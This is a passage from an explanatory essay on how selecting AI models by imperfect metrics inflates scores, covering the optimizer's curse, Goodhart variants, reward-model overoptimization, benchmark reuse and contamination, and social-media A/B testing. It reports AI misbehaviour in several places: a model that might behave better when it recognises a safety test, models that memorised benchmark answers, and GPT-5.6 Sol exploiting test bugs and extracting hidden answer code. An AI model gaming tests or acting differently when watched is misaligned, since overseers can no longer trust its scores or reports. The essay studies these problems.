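Choosing by this metric is still much better than choosing at random, which would gain nothing on average. But it is a mistake to treat 2.64 as the actual gain, since even a perfect metric would gain only 1.87.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In decision analysis, analysts rank options by estimates such as expected profit, and the paper showed that people who choose the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In an example with three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. The average shortfall is 0.54 if each option is one standard deviation better than the next, and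 0.07 if each is three standard deviations better. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced results from a faulty simulation.

The curse is therefore worst when the candidates are nearly equal, like the last few checkpoints of a run. The developer's choice then hardly matters, but most of the improvement in the score is not real. Adding candidates makes the curse worse, but slowly. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the shortfall for equally good options at about two standard deviations with 30 options, and the same calculation gives about 3.2 with 1,000.

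Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each score with what the developer expected before seeing it. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the remedy halves every score. The same checkpoint still ranks first, but the developer has a more realistic estimate of how good it is. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 on a test whose error variance is 3, and another scores 2 on a test whose error variance is 0.25. If true values have a variance of 1, the first score shrinks to 0.75 and the second to 1.6, so the second candidate is the better choice. Developers can estimate the error variance by repeating a test, as the Olmo team did.

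### Four choices in a row

If the developer makes four such choices, each among 20 variants of the previous winner, and the errors are independent each time, the recorded gains add up to 10.56 and the real gains to 5.28. The developer overestimates the total gain by a factor of two, but the model still improves at every stage. The developer could measure the real improvement by testing the final model on new questions.

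Things can go worse if the error is a real trait of the model. Let the metric be

M = V + H

where H is a trait that raises the score but that nobody tracks. In a chatbot, H might be how much more readily the model agrees with users than the original did. A little more agreement does hardly any damage, while a lot makes the model useless as an adviser. Suppose the harm is 0.2 × H², so that the model's net value is V − 0.2 × H². The 0.2 is invented. New test questions will not expose H, because the model really does have the trait and the metric will favour it again.

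V and H have the same spread among the variants at each stage, so each round of selection adds 1.32 to both on average. Ignoring the spread around these averages, the totals are:

| Stages completed | Metric | V | H | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 5.28 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 7.92 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.14 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 10.56 | 5.28 | 5.28 | 5.58 | −0.30 |

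The metric rises by 2.64 with each of the four changes, but the model ends up slightly worse than it began. Any one of the changes, applied alone to the original model, adds 0.97 to its net value. Four teams could therefore each test one change honestly and find a real improvement, but make the model worse when their changes are combined. OpenAI suspects that something like this happened with the ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025.

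After two stages, the metric also no longer predicts net value. Among the next 20 variants, the correlation between score and net value is about zero because the benefit of a higher V and the harm of a higher H roughly cancel out. Someone who examined the model at that point and noticed H could stop at 1.25 or subtract a penalty for H from the metric, but software that reads only the metric would have no basis for doing either.

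This result assumes that every stage favours the same trait and that harm grows faster than benefit. If each stage increased a different trait, with its own harm of 0.2 times that trait's square, each of the four stages would add 0.97 and the net value would be 3.89. If harm were proportional to H, each stage would have the same effect as the first, so a change that passed its test alone would also help in combination.

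The shared trait is plausible when several stages use similar metrics, such as a reward model and an A/B test that both reflect what users like at first glance. Accelerating harm is plausible for some traits, such as agreeableness or answer length, but there's no general reason to expect it. The exact numbers mean little, since with a harm of 0.1 × H², all four stages would help and a fifth would be the first to do damage. Counting the spread would add about 0.13 of harm per stage, lowering the totals but leaving the second stage as the best place to stop.

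The example also assumes that improvements in V remain as easy to find as they were at the start. If later variants differ less in V than in H, selection raises H more than V. If the spread in V halves, a round of selection adds 1.67 to H and only 0.42 to V.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Random luck and an untracked trait break the link between score and value in different ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link can break, and all four have counterparts in model development.

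Regressional Goodhart is essentially the optimiser's curse, in which anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. This happens when developers choose checkpoints by benchmark score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem unavoidable with any inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, describes it as probably the easiest of the four types of Goodhart effect to beat, since Bayesian methods can correct for it.

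In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a range where the relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the developer's formula was only ever roughly right. The linear formula for data mixtures fitted three mixtures perfectly, but its optimum was to train only on web text. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The four-stage example is also extremal, although it reaches the extreme in small steps. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate, because typical cases show no sign of it.

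Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric is correlated with quality but raising the metric doesn't raise quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from reinforcement learning. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, so a reward model could learn to use length as a sign of quality. Training against it would then produce longer answers that are no better. Another example is benchmark questions leaking into the training data, which raises the score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

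Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, supposedly from colonial India, of people breeding cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. A company that sells training data and earns more when its customers' benchmark scores rise has a similar incentive to include text that resembles the benchmarks. The model itself could also be the adversary in offline evaluation, if it recognised a safety test and behaved better during it than in normal use. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments weren't capable enough to manipulate a metric deliberately, and warned that their results might no longer apply once models were.

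### When a few errors are enormous

With normally distributed errors, selection on a noisy metric always finds some value, and harder selection finds more. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds 10 to 1,000 points. With 20 candidates, there is only a 2% chance that any of them triggers the bug, and the winner is worth about 1.3, as before. With 10,000 candidates, about ten will trigger it. The one that gains the most points from the bug wins, so the winner's true value is about average, which is lower than with 20 candidates.

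Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. An error X has a heavy-tailed distribution if the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Income and losses from natural disasters are often roughly like this, while height is not. If the score is V + X, V and X are independent, and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then

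average of V among candidates scoring above s → average of V among all candidates, as s → ∞

Extremely strict selection is then no better than choosing at random, because an extreme score nearly always results from one huge error and carries almost no information about V. If instead the error has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected candidates grows without limit as s rises.

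*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same basic model and finds that score and value are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, where developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

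D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, and P(x) is the probability that the trained model does. The penalty seems to guarantee that a model with a small D is still much like the original.

When rewards are heavy-tailed, keeping D small does not prevent the average reward from becoming meaningless. Suppose one response in a million from the original model has a reward above 1,000 because of an error in the reward model. Training that raises the frequency of such responses to one in 100 increases the average reward by about 10 or more, for a D of only about 0.08. If one response in a trillion has a reward above a million, training can produce the same increase by raising the frequency of these responses to one in 100,000, and D falls to about 0.00015. The model almost always answers as it did before, so it is no more useful. If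 rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a D of at least 50.

This shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice both the reward and the divergence would more likely become large, in which case the model might still improve. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot with the larger one. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found no sequence worth using occasionally to raise the average reward. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average by less than 0.03, for a D of about 13.

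This is mildly reassuring about reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. A developer can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. Benchmark accuracy is already capped at 100%. Capping is a problem when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a capped reward would give a share-trading program the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Light tails do not make selection safe if the metric's error depends on the true quality of the response. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the metric is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors are large for mediocre responses and zero for very good or very bad ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to mediocre responses whose errors happened to raise their scores, however strict the selection. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and quality explains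 why other researchers have seen quality fall under heavy optimisation, even though the reward models Kwa's team tested had light tails.

### Reusing the same test questions

The four-stage calculation assumed that the errors at each stage were independent. But developers usually reuse the same benchmarks, so a model that happens to suit a particular set of questions keeps its advantage from one stage to the next. A score on held-out data becomes less trustworthy once earlier results on that data have influenced the model.

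Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much selecting on a holdout set can inflate the score on that set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label. The numbers were unrelated to the label, so no method could be right more than half the time on new data. They then built a predictor in a way that looks careful. They found numbers that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the holdout set too, and combined the best 500. The predictor was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set and about half the time on fresh data.

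Each correlation was a tiny fluke, but the holdout check had selected flukes that pointed the same way in both sets, and 500 of them added up. A model development team that adds every data source that slightly improves a benchmark could do something similar, although real data sources, unlike random numbers, are useful.

Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the holdout set. The developer submits a model, and the program compares its scores on the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that there is no sign of overfitting. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise. Each noisy answer uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out the program stops answering. Overfitting to the holdout set requires information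 about it, so the program gives out as little as possible. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 numbers were informative, and the method still found a good predictor.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a certain margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds new scores to a multiple of the margin. If the best accuracy so far is 80.0% and the margin is 0.5 points, a submission that gets 80.3% still shows as 80.0%, and one that gets 80.7% shows as 80.5%. The team therefore can't learn anything from small fluctuations, which are mostly noise.

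Blum and Hardt show that if the organisers report every score, the leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could make it ten times as large. Under the Ladder, their upper limit on the error grows only with the cube root of a logarithm, so the same increase in submissions would raise it by about a quarter at most.

To test this, they simulated a team that submitted random guesses, kept those that happened to get more than half the labels right, and took a majority vote among them. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 test labels, the vote scored much better than chance, although it was no better than chance on new data. With the Ladder, the gap between the leaderboard score and true accuracy stayed small, because each lucky new best score made the next one harder to achieve.

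Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a competition on judging photographs. The ranking under the Ladder was nearly the same as the original one, and there had been little overfitting in the original competition. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one are already doing something like the Ladder. This makes reusing a test set less worrying than it appeared in the experiment on random numbers, at least when developers ignore small differences. Software that always keeps the higher-scoring model acts on small differences unless someone has programmed it to require a minimum improvement.

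The guarantee also weakens when one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up to the Ladder, calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The paper concerns competitions, but a company is in much the same position when ten of its teams test their changes against the same benchmark and share what works.

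Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder would help with H in the four-stage example. Both keep a score close to what the same metric would give on unlimited new data. If the metric gives agreeable models higher scores, it will do so on new data too, so the developer needs a different metric or a person to look at the answers.

### Compounding across a whole pipeline

Dwork and colleagues also describe data analysis as a chain of steps, each of which uses the same data and the results of all earlier steps, and prove limits on how much overfitting can build up. Of these theories, this is the closest to a development pipeline, but it covers only errors from reusing one dataset. In a pipeline, the model also changes at each stage, and the metric often does too.

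None of the studies described so far measures how the side effects of selection accumulate from the choice of data mixture through to release. The closest evidence covers two stages at a time, as in the weight-decay experiment, where the best choice for pre-training was bad for fine-tuning. This differs from the problem of several choices that are each good on their own but together produce a bad model.

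A small experiment could test for that directly. A developer could take four stages and choose either by the metric or at random at each one, which gives 16 combinations. It could then train a few small models for each combination and measure something none of the metrics covers, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. If the effects add up, the effect of all four choices together should roughly equal the sum of their separate effects. In the invented example, the separate effects on net value sum to 3.89, while the four choices together give −0.30.

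## Measurements of what selection on a metric does to real quality

The theory shows how a score and real quality can diverge, but not how far they diverge in practice. Finding that out requires a second measure of quality that played no part in the selection. For a chatbot, the obvious measure is human judgment, but these experiments need so many judgments that researchers have mostly used a substitute.

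### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it score 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one, and used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for the chatbot's responses.

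It used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n responses to a prompt and software keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model. The chatbot's weights don't change. The other method was reinforcement learning, which does change them. For both, the team measured how far the responses had moved from those of the original chatbot, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. For best-of-n sampling this is simply

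D = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √D, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The original chatbot's average score is zero. In the best-of-n curve, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start and β determines how quickly the gain wears off. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

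| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred responses, and even choosing from far too many does only modest damage, because d grows very slowly with n. With reinforcement learning, by contrast, d grew at a steady rate in the experiments, because D grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

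Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the chatbot eventually writes responses unlike any in the small reward model's training data.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More training labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. The usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though this result may depend on the settings.

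The main weakness of the design is that the gold model stands in for human judges. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and the gold model it learned from, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The small models also shared the gold model's basic design, so they may have made some of the same errors. Quality could start to fall sooner if people judged it.

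### What later work confirmed and added

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 comparing the answers in place of a gold model. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

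The 2022 experiments gave no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. Their theory, which treats the task as picking the best of many random numbers from noisy comparisons, says that roughly

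largest possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and D)

where M is the number of comparisons. Once D exceeds log M, the data contain too little information to guide further optimisation. The measured gains grew with √(log M) as predicted, and the fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. A developer with a hundred times as much feedback can therefore optimise somewhat harder, but nowhere near a hundred times harder.

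Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing responses instead of training a chatbot. They propose testing human preferences and real training next.

### New photographs for old tests

The evidence from image recognition is much more reassuring. By 2019, researchers had been tuning their models on the same photographs from ImageNet, and the same tiny images from CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. In theory, reusing test sets this way means that much of their apparent progress could have been luck with those particular images.

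Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets. They took images from the original sources, gave the people who labelled them the original instructions, and ran a decade's worth of models on the results. These are some of them:

| Test | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
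|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model scored lower on the new test, but the ranking hardly changed. Each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain on the new test of 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, the gain on the new test would have been less than one point.

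Accuracy probably fell on the new ImageNet test just because its photographs were harder. When Recht and colleagues built another version from the photographs whose labels the most workers had agreed with, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a bias in how the new photographs had been matched to the old ones. Correcting for it explained all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

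Overfitting might still have lowered every model's new score by about the same amount, and this experiment could not have detected it. A uniform drop would matter to someone who needs to know how often a model is right, but it wouldn't lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. It splits each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Competitors can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but they learn their scores on the private part only at the end. Since both parts come from the same source, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap between the scores.

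*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the average gap was within 2 points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private one. Five had larger gaps; one of these had a faulty split, and the other four had very little test data, such as 90 public examples or recordings from seven people.

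Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the team also looked at the top tenth in the four largest competitions. In one, public accuracy was about a percentage point too high, and in another it was about a percentage point too low. Finer statistical tests detected signs of overfitting, but the effects were small even with up to 35,000 submissions.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as protection. Many tests for language models, such as HumanEval, are far smaller.

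Kaggle competitors can overfit the public ranking by tuning their submissions to it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition on detecting Higgs bosons in which the team leading the public ranking finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024) compares AI agents with the private rankings of past Kaggle competitions because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. A program that keeps tuning until the visible score goes up is more like the Higgs team than like a typical competitor.

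### Why heavy reuse did so little damage

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes how inaccurate scores can become when many models are tested on the same examples. If researchers choose k models in advance and test them on n examples, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log k / n). If each model builds on earlier scores in the most harmful way, the largest error can reach about √(k / n). For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, these errors are about 1 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

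The worst case requires someone to collect flukes and combine them, as Dwork and colleagues did with random numbers. Ordinary researchers don't do this, and they may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder.

Models are also more alike than their scores suggest. Mania and colleagues took 66 ImageNet models and checked, for each pair, how often both were right or both were wrong about a photograph. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Two similar models benefit from the same lucky pictures, and shared luck cannot decide which of them wins. For two equally accurate models, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

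√(share of photographs that only one of them gets right / n)

This gives 0.17 points for the real models and 0.28 for independent ones. The similarity remained high in two large automated searches, one over hyperparameters and one over network designs. This supports delegating such searches, though the result may not hold for a search that can change the training data or rewrite the program.

### Private trials on a public leaderboard

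LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks the better one. Software turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Visitors keep bringing new prompts, so companies have no fixed set of questions to memorise.

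A company can raise its leaderboard score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena let a small group of companies do this privately, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covers. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage this way even if its versions were identical or nearly so.

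The 100-point gain probably overstates the role of luck. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions. If each version received 3,000 votes, random variation in the votes would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, and the best of ten identical versions would gain about 10. A much larger gain requires either very few votes or versions that differ in how much visitors like them.

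LMArena could remove the luck by discarding the trial votes and scoring the chosen version on new votes. The comparison would still be unfair to a company that had entered only one version, because its rivals could publish whichever version best suited the visitors' tastes.

### Tests that reject correct answers

The ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training pictures, but language models learn from the web, which may also contain their test questions. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, shows the effect this can have. A model has to fix a fault, and software checks the fix by running tests that the model can't see. Experienced engineers had already screened the problems in 2024.

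OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the problems to be seriously flawed. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested.

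This makes 82 flawed problems in a benchmark of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, one of the easiest ways for a model to gain another point was to have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem didn't state, and the software version that had introduced it. Models from Anthropic and Google could also recite details of some problems or their solutions.

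OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's problems were broken too. A review by researchers and AI agents counted 200 broken problems out of 731. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 problems, so the top model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. It may have passed some of those because their tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

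These faults had much less effect when models were weaker. If two models solve 20% and 30% of the problems, a few dozen faulty ones are unlikely to reverse their order. When models solve 80%, the same faults could easily change which checkpoint a developer keeps.

### How to score cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often gained points by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of such cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated the result in three ways:

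| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. The last is about 24 times as high. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

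Software that ranked versions of an agent by how many tests they passed would in effect use the last row and favour versions that cheat more. Counting cheating as failure is better, but it only works for detected cheating, so selecting on that score would still favour a version whose cheating was harder to spot.

### When selection has been safe

The Kaggle results are consistent with those from reward models. Kaggle's private examples measure the same thing as its public ones, so comparing the two scores can show whether a high score was luck, but not whether the target was badly chosen. If every competitor had exploited the same mistake in the labels, both scores would have gone up. The gold reward model was separate from the one that the chatbot was optimised against, so comparing their scores could expose a badly chosen target.

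Selection has therefore proved safest where the test set was large and the score measured something very close to the goal, as with naming the object in a photograph. Even thousands of attempts did little harm in such cases. With a learned reward model, choosing among a few responses is safer than training against the score for a long time. Neither result justifies trusting a metric when the answers are on the web or the model can tamper with the scoring.

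Fresh data can help in reinforcement learning too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated what would happen if developers covered the same distance d in k rounds, collecting new labels and training a new reward model before each. The final gold score would rise by

β × d × log k

With β = 0.2 and d = 3, four rounds would add about 0.8. They did not test this, and the formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the judge's preferences are correct.

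## How social media platforms launched changes by metrics

Since long before chatbots, social media companies have chosen between versions of their products by watching how users behave. Lawsuits and leaks have made some of their internal decisions public, so this is one of the few areas where outsiders can see what managers did when a metric conflicted with their own staff's concerns.

### From proposal to launch

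A feed like Facebook's is a ranked list of posts. Software scores the posts that a user could see and puts the highest-scoring ones first. The core of the score is usually a weighted sum of predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments and other actions:

score = w₁ × p(click) + w₂ × p(like) + w₃ × p(comment) + …

Each p is the estimated probability that this user will take that action, and each w is its weight. The full formula often has hundreds more terms. This description comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms.

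Suppose a ranking team wants to give comments more weight. It runs an A/B test of the change for a week or two. Bing (2013), Microsoft's search engine, describes starting with a small group and then expanding to about 10% of users. The ranking team compares a few headline metrics, such as time spent or the number of people who visit each day, and checks guardrail metrics, which are figures that must not fall, such as revenue. At a launch review, managers look at the results and decide whether everyone gets the change.

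Companies trust these tests because their employees are bad at guessing what will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four ways in which platforms use metrics:

| Use | Typical metrics |
|---|---|
| Ranking posts | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
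| Deciding on a launch after one or two weeks | Changes in clicks, views and quality |
| Judging a team's launches over 6 to 12 months | Changes in views, daily users and quality |
| Setting goals for a team or the whole company | Daily users, revenue, quality |

Software ranks the posts without human review. People are involved in the other three, but the metrics may still largely determine what they decide.

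The third use is to catch declines that are too small for a guardrail to detect in any single launch. If every launch lowers some figure by 0.1% and the test can't detect anything below 0.3%, every launch passes, and after 50 launches the figure is about 5% lower. To measure the combined effect, platforms keep a holdout, a group of users who get none of the new features for several months, and compare it with everyone else.

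### A bug that raised revenue

The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the measure a company uses to choose between versions in an A/B test. It can be a single metric or a weighted combination of several. A company that chooses a poor OEC can end up favoring a worse product, as Kohavi and colleagues found at Bing.

Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. The number of different queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who hadn't found what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were more useful relative to the results. If Microsoft had used either figure as its overall evaluation criterion (OEC), it would have launched the bug.

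Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month, with two queries in each. That makes 20,000 queries. A bug raises this to 2.4 queries per session, but some people get annoyed and come back less often, so the average falls to 9.5 sessions. The total is now 22,800, an increase of 14%, although the product is worse. (These numbers are invented.)

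An A/B test fixes the number of users, so only queries per session and sessions per user can change. Microsoft wanted fewer queries per session, provided people found their answers, and more sessions per user, on the theory that satisfied people return. It made sessions per user a key part of Bing's overall evaluation criterion (OEC). In a later textbook, Kohavi, Tang and Xu add that revenue alone would be a poor OEC because it could lead a company to plaster its site with ads.

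Amazon had a similar problem with pop-up ads. Greg Linden, who worked there, recalls on his blog, glinden (2012), that the ads won A/B tests and stayed up for months. Presumably plenty of people at Amazon disliked them, but the company took them down only when it could show, using a second metric, that they were hurting customers' happiness and revenue in the long term.

### Meaningful social interactions

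In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz based on internal documents, reports that the company responded that December with a plan for a new ranking metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It assigned different point values to likes, comments and other interactions. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented MSI in January 2018 as a way to prioritise personal connections.

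The weights were supposed to reflect how much an interaction meant to people. According to Nieman Lab (2021), an emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like because it took an extra step and seemed to show a stronger feeling. The emojis included an angry face. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of liking a political post, and a 3% chance of reacting angrily to that post. With one point for a like and five for a reaction, the photo scores 0.10 and the political post scores 0.17, so the political post ranks first. If a reaction also counted for one point, the political post would score 0.05 and rank below the photo.

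A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Facebook employees warned in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts, according to the News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices*. The alliance represents publishers, who had their own quarrel with Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, which depended on Facebook to spread its content, complained to the company by email that posts that provoked arguments about race did well while news videos and articles about animals struggled (Wall Street Journal, 2021).

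Facebook also surveyed users, and in a 2018 test MSI raised the number who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting an effect of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people in each group, so with 50,000 in each, the survey could have detected a tiny effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that switching one person's feed to MSI had little effect on that person's well-being.

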